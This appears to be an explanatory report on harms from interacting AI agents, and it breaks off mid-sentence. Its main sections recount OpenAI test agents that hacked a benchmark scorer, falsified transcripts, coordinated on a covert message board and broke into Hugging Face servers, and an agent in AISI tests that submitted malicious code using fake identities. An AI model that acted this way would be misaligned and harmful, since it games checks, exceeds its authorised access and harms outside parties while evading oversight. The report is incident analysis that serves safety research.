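# Incidents caused by interacting AI agents: how they arise and how they can be detected and reported

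## AI agents, groups of agents and incidents

An AI agent is an AI model running in software that lets it take many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or an email account. Companies use agents to write programs, answer customers and search documents. As the number of agents grows, they interact more often. They edit the same files, queue for the same computers, trade and exchange messages. Their combined actions can cause harm even when each agent did roughly what it was asked to do. People who collect reports of AI failures have mostly had a simpler case in mind, in which a single system fails and harms someone.

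### Agents, runs and transcripts

Unlike a chatbot that answers one question, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the result and starts again. An agent fixing a bug, for example, reads the error message, changes a line, runs the tests and, if they fail, tries something else. The model only produces text, so a surrounding program, called the harness, turns that text into actions and feeds the results back to the model. An agent is therefore the model and the harness together, and the same model can be used in many different agents. Words like "plan" describe a pattern of behaviour here and, as Reid and colleagues note, do not imply human-like understanding or intent.

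A run is one execution of one agent on one task, from start to stop. A company can have thousands of runs of the same agent going at once. Each has its own instructions and history and acts as a separate entity. Two runs on the same task can end differently because a model's output varies from one attempt to the next.

The transcript is the full record of one run: its inputs, the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and its outputs. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing by the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript by stating that it has booked the flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. When there are other agents, a transcript is also incomplete because it covers only what passed through one of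 them. It may show that a file changed between two readings, but not which other agent changed it or why.

### How agents come to interact

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to interact. Reid and colleagues count any channel of influence as a link between agents, including a folder that both can read and write, so two agents can form a multi-agent system without ever exchanging a message. Agents running on computers isolated from one another do not form one, however many there are. Developers often use the term more narrowly, for agents that someone has set up to work together.

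In a designed team, one agent usually starts others, called sub-agents, and gives them their instructions. In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent plans the search and then creates sub-agents that look for information at the same time. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested a main agent that could run up to 20 sub-agents at once. In the basic set-up, the main agent decided how many to start, how to divide the work and how to check the results. Teams can work for a long time with little supervision. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes setting 16 agents to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The agents worked on a shared body of code and produced 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions.

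Agents can also interact without belonging to a team, because they work in the same place. For example, one employee's agent might edit a document while another employee's agent is summarising it, or both might book the same meeting room. Some organisations plan for this. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes agents that maintain one codebase together, each with its own task and schedule, under goals that people set. It also warns of uncoordinated use, in which people run fleets of personal agents on the side and duplicate one another's work.

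Agents of different organisations can also interact in a market or an online service. A shopper's personal agent may write to a retailer's customer-service agent, and competing sellers may use agents to set prices and monitor one another's listings. According to Reid and colleagues, consumer agents are already starting to appear as "users" of services that companies designed for people.

Which of these boundaries a link crosses affects who can control the agents and what rules apply. Inside one organisation, somebody controls every agent and can, in principle, stop them all. On a shared platform, contracts and platform rules apply, but each participant controls only its own agents. On the open internet, there may be no rules that bind both sides, and a company may not know whose agent it is dealing with.

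### How common multi-agent deployment is

Teams of agents designed to work together are still unusual outside programming. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups, and concluded that as of mid-2026 coordination by design "is rare". They found that organisations have plenty of agents but seldom connect them. Where a company does link several, one agent typically passes a customer's query to a specialist agent and takes no further part. These findings come from conversations with a selection of firms and may not be representative. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy".

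Programming is the exception, though how often agents delegate depends heavily on the product. *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes a test in which agents answer questions about large bodies of code, which suits delegation. Two Claude models started at least one sub-agent in 96% and 99% of attempts, while two Gemini models with a similar tool did so in about 1% or fewer. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) examined programmers' own configurations and found 450 sub-agent definitions across 131 code repositories, with a median of two per repository. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, recommends using a single agent until parallel exploration clearly justifies its cost. It cites an estimate that multi-agent systems process about fifteen times as much text as a chat does. Only one of the eleven products had adopted A2A, an open protocol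 for communication between agents.

Higher figures may include agents that work alone. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025) reports that 57% of organisations in a survey of over 500 technical leaders use agents for multi-stage workflows, but a single agent can carry out every stage of a workflow. All of these figures concern agents that somebody connected on purpose and leave out those that interact only because they use the same calendar or codebase, so they probably understate how much interaction there is.

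### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The most widely used definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, start from a distinction between actual and potential harm. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads to actual harm, directly or indirectly. Four kinds of harm count:

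- injury or damage to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Financial loss to a company counts as harm to property, so the definition covers much more than physical accidents. The OECD also has a category of serious incidents, for which laws have their own definitions.

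An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is an event that could have led to an incident but did not. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, but a hazard can also exist before anything has happened. For example, an office agent's unlimited access to the company's payment account is a hazard. If the agent orders 1,000 chairs instead of 10 and a clerk cancels the order in time, that is a near miss. If the company has to pay for the chairs, it is an incident.

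Investigators in other fields value near misses because they reveal the causes of accidents before anyone gets hurt. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that aviation, healthcare and industrial operations have formal systems for reporting near misses as well as accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also includes near-miss reporting among the design choices it draws from nine case studies of safety-critical industries.

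The OECD's wording allows these terms to cover more than one system, and Perset and Aranda's notes on both definitions expressly include interactions between two or more AI systems, "including agentic AI systems". Any problem in reporting incidents that involve interacting agents therefore comes from reporting forms and habits rather than the definitions.

### Safety incidents and security incidents

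AI incidents include safety incidents, in which the AI system harms others, and security incidents, in which someone attacks the system. In one safety incident that Ezell and colleagues mention, an agent with access to a user's computer made unintended changes that left the machine unusable. Their main security example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that meant an outsider's email could make the assistant disclose confidential data. Researchers reported the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it.

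Safety reports and security reports contain different information. A safety report centres on what the system did and who was harmed. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that security reports assume a malicious attacker and a system whose operator is the victim, and require more information about the attacker. An incident caused by AI agents can fit both categories. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, the platform suffered a security incident. But the agents had gone beyond the limits their developer intended, so for OpenAI the same event looks like a safety failure.

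### The ordinary incident report and its four assumptions

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give a good example of an ordinary incident report. They gathered 88 possible items from four existing frameworks, including a public database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The names of the system and of the organisation that developed or deployed it are optional.

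Perset and colleagues give a table of examples of how a system can relate to an incident, starting with a self-driving car that misreads a road signal and causes a collision. The OECD form suits this case well because the case has one system (the car), one operator (the company that runs it), one identifiable fault (the misreading) and one harm (the crash). The OECD did not set these as conditions, and the form accepts several systems and several organisations. It also has a box to tick where an incident involves the interaction of multiple AI systems, but the box is optional and leads only to a short answer, and the table of causes uses the phrase "the AI system" throughout. Ezell and colleagues' scheme for analysing incidents is far more detailed, but it also follows a chain of causes through one agent: how its developers built it, what situation it met and where its handling of the task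 broke down.

Naming a single system in an incident report can fail to explain an incident caused by interacting agents. Suppose two colleagues who are due to meet the same client each have a scheduling agent. One has told the agent to keep mornings free, and the other has asked for free afternoons. Each agent moves the meeting whenever it finds it at the wrong time, and after thirty notices of a new time the client takes their business elsewhere. A reporter could enter the name and version of the scheduling product, quite possibly the same for both agents. The entry would be accurate but nearly useless, because either agent alone would have moved the meeting only once.

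When agents from different organisations interact, no single operator runs them all. Suppose a shopper's agent asks a furniture shop's agent to change an order to a larger table, but the shop's agent treats the request as a second order and the shopper pays for two tables. One company supplied the shopper's agent, while the shop rents its agent from a specialist supplier that built it on someone else's model. Each side has its own agent's transcript and a reason to think the other side's agent misunderstood. Pustozerova and colleagues list possible origins of such an incident when one agent acts on a task from another, including the party that started the process, the data, a tool and faulty communication between the agents.

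An incident can lack an identifiable fault even when every record is available. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) gives a simple example in which one agent renames a function (a named piece of a program) while another writes new code that calls it by the old name. Each piece of work is correct on its own, but the combined program breaks. Pustozerova and colleagues make the general point that an incident can arise from the interaction between components even when each performs as expected. A reporter could fairly record the example as operator error, which in the OECD's table covers incorrect configuration, because someone let two agents edit the same code without any coordination. But that fault lies in how the work was arranged, and an investigator who reads the two transcripts will not find an agent that made a mistake.

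An incident may consist of many small harms rather than a single one. Suppose several online shops let agents set the price of the same kettle. In simulated markets run by Anthropic, pricing agents that could not communicate privately still matched one another's prices to the penny through the public listings. If the shops' agents did the same and kept the price high, thousands of buyers would each pay a little too much. The harm would have no particular date, and no buyer would lose enough to file a report. The OECD's definition allows for a series of events, and Perset and Aranda note that small incidents can add up to a serious one. But someone would first have to notice the pattern, which is hard when each buyer sees only one price and each shop sees only its own agent doing its job.

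## Agents meant to work alone that worked together

The best-documented case of harm from interacting agents began in a test that OpenAI had designed for agents working alone. The test, in July 2026, measured how well the company's models could attack software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct access to the internet. About 1,200 of these agents found a shared place to leave messages, and about 700 of them later took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, which no person directed.

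Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI's own reports and an outside inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the message board. Because they relied heavily on AI agents to read this material, their counts of messages are more reliable than their counts of motives.

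The agents' written reasoning is full of exclamations and words like "altruistic". In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar objects to retellings that take this language at face value and would prefer accounts closer to an air-crash report.

### From a note to a message board

The behaviour first appeared two months earlier, during training. On 12 May an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note asking for it. The note was in a package repository, an internal store of software that OpenAI let its agents use. The next day other agents found such notes and began adding their own. According to OpenAI, the company had given its agents a shared login, so they did not have to break into anything to do this.

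By 4 July the agents were using the repository so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July. Some staff had noticed the activity, but the people in charge of the response did not realise how much the agents were communicating.

The main test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a secret string, called a flag. Some of the tasks are impossible because the flaw gives no route to the flag. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 40%, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). The instructions made clear that an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way.

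OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. On the evening of 8 July, one of them, which took the name PHASEONE10841 from its task, concluded that the task was impossible because the program discarded the output that the flaw produced. It had already noticed traces of other agents in the repository, so it posted a request for ideas. A few agents had been exchanging messages elsewhere in the repository for some hours, but the new message board soon became busier. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

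Those 1,200 were a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched, and not a random sample. Agents usually came across the board while looking for a way round a task they could not solve. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 198 that no model had solved. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, adds in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat, so the agents that found it may have been easier to influence. What they did next therefore shows how agents behaved once they were stuck and looking for shortcuts, and may not be typical of the other agents.

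### Coordinators and collective projects

Within an hour of the first message, one agent suggested that public information was enough to work out the flag for any task. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had a universal cheat in less than four hours. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so an agent could have submitted the flag and received full marks.

Instead they carried on for days. Some agents had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a scorer that also checks whether the agent used the intended flaw. They concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them, and they told the others. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. Most of what the swarm did afterwards, including the attack on Hugging Face, followed from this mistake.

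On 9 July a new agent joined the board with the same impossible task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a full set of notes, and the new agent became the main coordinator. It directed work on three approaches: replacing the target program with one that an agent could exploit, altering the record of what agents had done, and interfering with the grading. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that led back to this coordinator.

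The agents also developed rules for sharing work. They used "HOLD" to tell others to wait and "VETO" to block a proposal, and some jobs had a named owner. In one case an agent wanted to replace a missing file that belonged to an unresponsive teammate. It looked up how another agent had handled a similar situation, announced a countdown, received no objection and went ahead. The owner later returned and posted its thanks. The rules worked less well when another agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and took their silence as consent. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had written them.

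Several projects depended on agents risking their own tasks. The scorer ran only after an agent had finished and could no longer observe anything. Some agents close to the end of their budgets therefore arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had stopped. This gained them nothing and could have spoiled their own results. Wijk and colleagues call these "self-risking experiments". The coordinator appointed recruiters to look for agents with little budget left, and the recruiters could be insistent. One agent promised to disable its own target program and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its word, arguing that its score was already lost and that the information would "save hundreds". The first agent appears to have gone through with the experiment.

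The volunteers often sacrificed little. Many had already seen their flag by cheating and expected the scorer to fail them anyway. One described its prospects as "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed reporting back from the scoring process still had something to lose. It set up such a report, then removed it minutes before submitting because the risk to its task seemed too high.

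Working together, the agents built easier versions of many target programs but never managed to replace the originals with them. They did learn to falsify some entries in their own transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found such entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, and all the entries they found were small tests. When agents reasoned about altering transcripts, they were considering the automated scorer, and the inquiry found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by people.

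### The turn to Hugging Face

The attack grew out of the search for clues about the scorer. On 9 July PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted Hugging Face dataset of another model's attempts at a related test, and asked whether anyone on the board had login details. The next day an agent found and posted login details that users had left exposed on the internet. The effort made little progress for the rest of that day. Agents asked for access to private datasets, and Hugging Face rejected some of them as bots.

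Early on 11 July the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose data. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period. By the afternoon about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned the attack. An agent called JAN183411 became able to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and was one of several coordinators, assigning others to separate "lanes" of work. It once asked the other agents to wait while it prepared the next step, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes another agent reasoning that it should wait for permission.

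Agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI. They went from a single server to administrative access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended their runs. The agents were already losing interest because the stolen data contained nothing useful about the scorer, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI notes that the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

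### The reasons agents gave

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
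| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully. If they are roughly right, most of these agents joined this attack because they thought it might help with their own task, and the wish to help other agents was a minor reason. That wish is easy to find elsewhere in the transcripts.

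Other agents also made the attack seem acceptable. Many agents recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One noted this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that paused because its next step would cause unauthorised harm. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI gives this as an example of agents failing to question goals from other agents. Wijk and colleagues suggest that agents may simply have treated messages on the board as instructions.

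A few agents held back. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen login details but decided not to delete or restart any servers. Agents could also restrain each other. One asked the board for consent to use a compromised account to email a dataset's owner. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent complied.

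No agent warned a human, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. One reasoned that reporting exposed login details was not its task, and another that there was no user to notify. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, where the only readers were other agents, most of them already taking part.

### What training and the test contributed

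OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence, unauthorised communication and agents adopting goals from one another. It attributes much of this behaviour to training.

Reward hacking means earning a reward by a route the designers did not intend. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original and copied it, and the reward it received made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's review found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them during one training run that contributed to the research model. That unreleased model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for most or all of the rest.

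OpenAI had also trained the research model to persist with long tasks. Its agents rarely gave up, and the more reasoning OpenAI allowed them, the more likely they were to use the message board.

The third influence was training in teamwork. OpenAI trains its models to divide a task among sub-agents using an official communication tool, and it believes the habit carried over to settings without the tool. Often an agent left a note to remind itself of something, and a second agent found the note, inferred that others were present and replied. Over the training run that OpenAI studied, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but the more serious kind, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

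This explanation is plausible, but it is a company's account of its own models and rests on training data that outsiders cannot examine. Even if a behaviour became more common during training, it may not have caused the incident. Outside researchers have tested parts of the explanation. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the incident, added a sentence to the agents' instructions saying that they had been trained to collaborate with other agents. The agents then asked other agents for help much more often. The study treats this result only as possible "crude evidence" about training, and that caution is justified because telling an agent about its training is different from training it.

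*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) recreated the first step of the incident with a group of agents, half of which could not finish their tasks. One line of configuration listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it, though nobody had assigned it to them. A difference this large from the control condition would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0003). This is good evidence that stuck agents will ask for help when they see somewhere to ask, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's case, where an agent first had to come up with the board.

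The criminologists Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, offer an explanation that depends less on the details of one model. They borrow it from the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1938 that people under pressure to reach a goal but without legitimate means will improvise others. One remedy that follows is a "sanctioned exit", such as an approved way for an agent to stop and report that its task is impossible. Lemieux and Abouzeid claim only that the incidents fit the pattern Merton described, not that they have shown the cause.

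Haldar sees the incident as more a systems problem than a problem with the models' goals, and there are good reasons to agree. OpenAI gave supposedly isolated agents a service that all of them could write to, set them tasks with no solution and ran them without the safeguards in its products. In a later test, OpenAI found that the standard instructions and harness from its products could cut the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Better systems would have contained the behaviour, but the lack of them does not explain why the agents rarely stopped, even though they often recognised that they were going beyond their task.

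### The AI Security Institute's case

Less than two weeks after the attack ended, a similar but smaller case occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

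AISI attributes the 19 actions primarily to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos 5 agent. The agent searched the internet for names from its exercise, found a real open-source project and wrongly treated it as part of the test. It then proposed a code change containing malicious code and created fake identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The run lasted 34.5 hours, according to a timeline reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026).

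Anderson's summary describes several agents coordinating while they pressured the maintainer. According to AISI, however, one agent pressured the maintainer and also created the accounts that vouched for the code. These accounts may well have looked like a group to the maintainer.

A later study suggests that an agent may attack a real person's project without encouragement from others. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) resumed the run in a simulation from a point just before the malicious code change. They edited the agent's summary of its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually recognised, when asked directly, that an attack would harm someone. Yet when left to continue the task, it attacked in every sample, even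 with 16 edits. An explicit section telling it not to attack stopped most attempts, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

An agent in the Hugging Face transcripts that wrote "peers doing it" may have been following the group, but Mythos 5 gave other justifications when it had no group to follow. For instance, it often claimed that the maintainer was simulated and gave poor reasons for this.

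Agents in the AISI tests influenced one another, though on a much smaller scale than at OpenAI. One left public messages on GitHub, a website where developers share code, offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and used. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which summarises AISI's technical report, adds that a Mythos 5 agent in a different run from the main attack exposed an access token, which works like a password, for its GitHub account. Agents in other runs found the token, took over the account and used a shared code repository as a message board. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent, which ran on a different company's model, also recovered the token and used the account, though no one had arranged for it to have access.

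Agents at OpenAI also left material for later runs. On 19 July, agents based on a different research model found material that earlier agents had stored in the package repository and used it to regain administrator access. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) describes the common pattern as isolated agents using a shared place they can write to as a communication channel. Stopping a run does not close the channel if messages and passwords stay where the next agent can read them.

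Difficult tasks also contributed to the misbehaviour at AISI. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve without going out of bounds. But AISI found that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly, so the apparent impossibility cannot fully explain the misbehaviour.

### Do swarms become more ambitious?

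Anderson argues that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them, for three reasons. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more resources, so it is more likely to get stuck and seek help from others. Agents within a swarm may occasionally acquire new goals, and ambitious goals should spread best because they give an agent more reason to influence its peers. Finally, when people or accidents break up swarms, the most persistent and best hidden ones survive.

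The agents in the OpenAI swarm were trying to pass a test, and they kept to that modest goal. Almost all the sampled agents joined the attack at least partly to learn about the scorer, and the main coordinator seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once other agents found no connection between the company's systems and the test. Anderson acknowledges that the swarm stayed focused on its unambitious goal and calls the evidence for the claim mixed.

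The agents did become much more ambitious in their methods, going from asking for a hint to controlling parts of another company's systems in about three days. OpenAI also describes agents that stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and login details that might be useful to the collective. This could be an early stage of the drift Anderson predicts, since an agent that gathers power for general use is no longer closely tied to one test. But neither OpenAI nor the outside inquiry reports agents adopting a larger purpose for that power. The harm did not depend on such a purpose, since the agents behind the serious intrusion at Hugging Face were trying to pass a test.

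The way the swarm formed fits only half of Anderson's first argument. Agents did look for help when they got stuck. But Anderson also expects that as models improve, the agents that get stuck most will be those with the most ambitious goals. The agents in the swarm got stuck because their tasks were impossible, and even a modest task can be impossible. The note of 12 May was a request for a single missing file. Anderson's prediction would require developers to stop giving agents broken tasks, and OpenAI admits that at the scale of its training it is difficult to make sure every problem has a proper solution.

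After OpenAI cleared the message board, agents in new runs built a second one for a new set of tasks. Anderson cites this as an example of survival. OpenAI notes that the model behind these agents had trained while the first board existed, so they may have learned the habit then. That would make the behaviour persistent, which is worrying, but it does not show that a swarm survived or that its goals grew. The second swarm lost its coordinators after little more than three days, too early to tell whether its goals would have changed.

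## Similar agents that fail together and errors that spread

Some agents in the OpenAI swarm got their mistaken idea of the scorer from the research paper behind the test, and others read it on the message board. The agents that separately misread the paper are an example of correlated failure, in which many agents make the same error because they share a model, a set of instructions or a source. The mistake's spread through the message board is a cascade, in which one agent's output becomes the next one's input.

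Correlated failures and spreading errors call for different remedies. Shutting down the message board would have kept agents from passing the mistake on, but not from misreading the paper. Correlated failures can happen among agents that have no effect on one another. If 100 companies run the same bookkeeping agent and it mishandles 29 February, all 100 send out wrong invoices, and isolating the agents would not help. The error becomes an interaction failure only if the agents jointly break something they share, for example if 100 simultaneous corrections overload a bank's payment system.

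It can be hard to tell from outside which of the two has happened. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, mention a public wiki where agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems left about 18,000 posts. One agent may have told others about such a place, or many may have found it separately because their tasks led them there. Wu and colleagues point out that agents' convergence on a shared board does not show how they got there.

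### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose that 100 agents each do one job a day, with a 1% chance of a serious error. On average, one agent errs per day. If the errors are independent, the chance that exactly k agents err on the same day is C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of 100. Adding this up for every k from 10 to 100 gives the chance that ten or more agents err on the same day, which is about 1 in 13 million.

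Now suppose that every error has the same cause, such as a misleading web page that all 100 agents read and that appears on one day in 100. All 100 agents err on the day it appears, so the chance that ten or more err at once is 1 in 100. That is about 130,000 times higher than if the agents erred independently.

Each agent still has an error rate of 1%, and the average is still one error per day. A company that tests its agents one at a time will therefore get the same result in both cases. It can see the difference only by comparing many agents over the same period.

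Real systems probably lie in between, but even a small proportion of shared errors makes agents fail together much more often. If nine tenths of each agent's errors are independent and one tenth come from a shared cause, ten or more agents will err together about once in 1,000 days, which is about 13,000 times as often as if all errors were independent.

A shared cause of failure also weakens the common safeguard of having agents check one another. Suppose three agents vote and each is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If their errors share one cause, the majority is wrong 1% of the time, so the two extra agents add nothing. This is a good reason to follow Anderson's advice that a monitor should be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different model family.

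### Agents that make the same choice

Experiments by Anthropic suggest that agents built on the same model can behave very similarly. In one, 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, each on its own branch, a separate line of work in a shared codebase. They could name their branches anything, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the researchers asked a group of agents to each build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program. Those with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

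A clash of branch names is a nuisance at most, but the job-queue experiment shows that the same tendency can do damage. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents soon set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A single agent asking that often might have got its job done sooner without bothering anyone, but here the damage came from many agents having the same idea and using the same queue.

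Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the model and its instructions. It also expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all be Claude models. This seems likely, though nobody has measured how much more they vary. Many agents may share an environment even when their instructions differ. Anderson's example is an AI developer's main codebase, where one harmful feature could affect every agent that works there.

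### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. The same measure works for errors among agents:

R = contacts per agent × chance that a contact passes the error on

"Contacts" here means the other agents that an agent reaches before someone corrects it. Suppose an agent with a wrong figure sends its work to 5 others and each has a 10% chance of adopting the figure. Then R is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which means that each agent with the wrong figure passes it on to 0.5 others on average. The error reaches an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 agents, including the first, and then dies out by itself.

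If the agent sends its work to 20 others instead, R is 20 × 0.1 = 2. The number of newly misled agents then doubles at each step on average, from 1 to 2 to 4, and reaches 1,024 at the tenth step if there are that many agents left to mislead. There is still a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that none of the first 20 contacts adopts the error, in which case it spreads no further.

The agents in the two examples are equally likely to accept an error. A company can therefore make a harmless error spread just by connecting its agents to more of the other agents, and it can lower R again by correcting errors sooner.

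Wu and colleagues use a version of this model that allows for several types of agent. They do not estimate R for any real system, because their experiments measure how readily an agent adopts bad behaviour, not how many others it would reach or how quickly it would recover. R cannot be estimated from the growth of OpenAI's message board either, because some stuck agents found the board on their own.

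R is also an average, so it can hide large differences between agents. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one plausible but outdated notice about a data source in a single agent's instructions, in each of six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. In five of the six, the error eventually reached every agent, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where a manager agent directs several workers, an error planted in the manager reached the whole team, while one planted in a worker reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other. Later corrections also came after more contaminated work, with one round before a correction at step 2 and almost four before a correction at step 6.

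In the model that Xie and colleagues fitted to their data, an error grows if it passes along the team's connections faster than agents drop it. Agents dropped the error in at most 2.5% of rounds, and in one type of team they never did, so the model predicts that an error will grow in almost any connected team. But the planted notice was part of an agent's own instructions, which agents have good reason to follow, so an ordinary mistake might spread less easily. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) takes a step towards predicting such differences, with a model that uses tests of individual agents to estimate how strongly errors will spread in their team.

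### False beliefs and lying sources

In March 2026, news reports described paid services that had filled the web with articles praising a smart wristband that did not exist. Several AI assistants then recommended the wristband. They could all find the same false articles, so this could happen without one assistant misleading another.

*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and examines what happens when agents also talk to one another. The researchers built a small artificial web and ran groups of six agents on it. In each group, one agent promoted an invented claim, and the other five had no instruction to favour it. Over ten rounds, the agents exchanged messages, kept private memories, and searched and added to the shared web. The researchers tested 540 claims on ten models. The models accepted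 between 0% and 9% of the claims when asked alone. By the end of the group discussions, between 34% and 96% of the honest agents accepted them, depending on the model and on who could message whom. Larger models did not reliably do better.

A shared false source, rather than a cascade, may account for much of this rise. All five honest agents could find the promoter's articles, and acceptance stayed high even when the researchers stopped honest agents from publishing their own. The agents also had little to check the claims against, because the claims concerned invented things that no genuine page on the artificial web mentioned. That does not fully explain the acceptance, since four models in the Qwen family usually came to accept even claims that the researchers had rated impossible.

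The false beliefs also outlasted their source. When Yu and colleagues removed the promoter halfway through, acceptance in two small models hardly changed over the remaining rounds. In one of those models, where 84% of agents accepted the claims if nobody intervened, the researchers compared several remedies:

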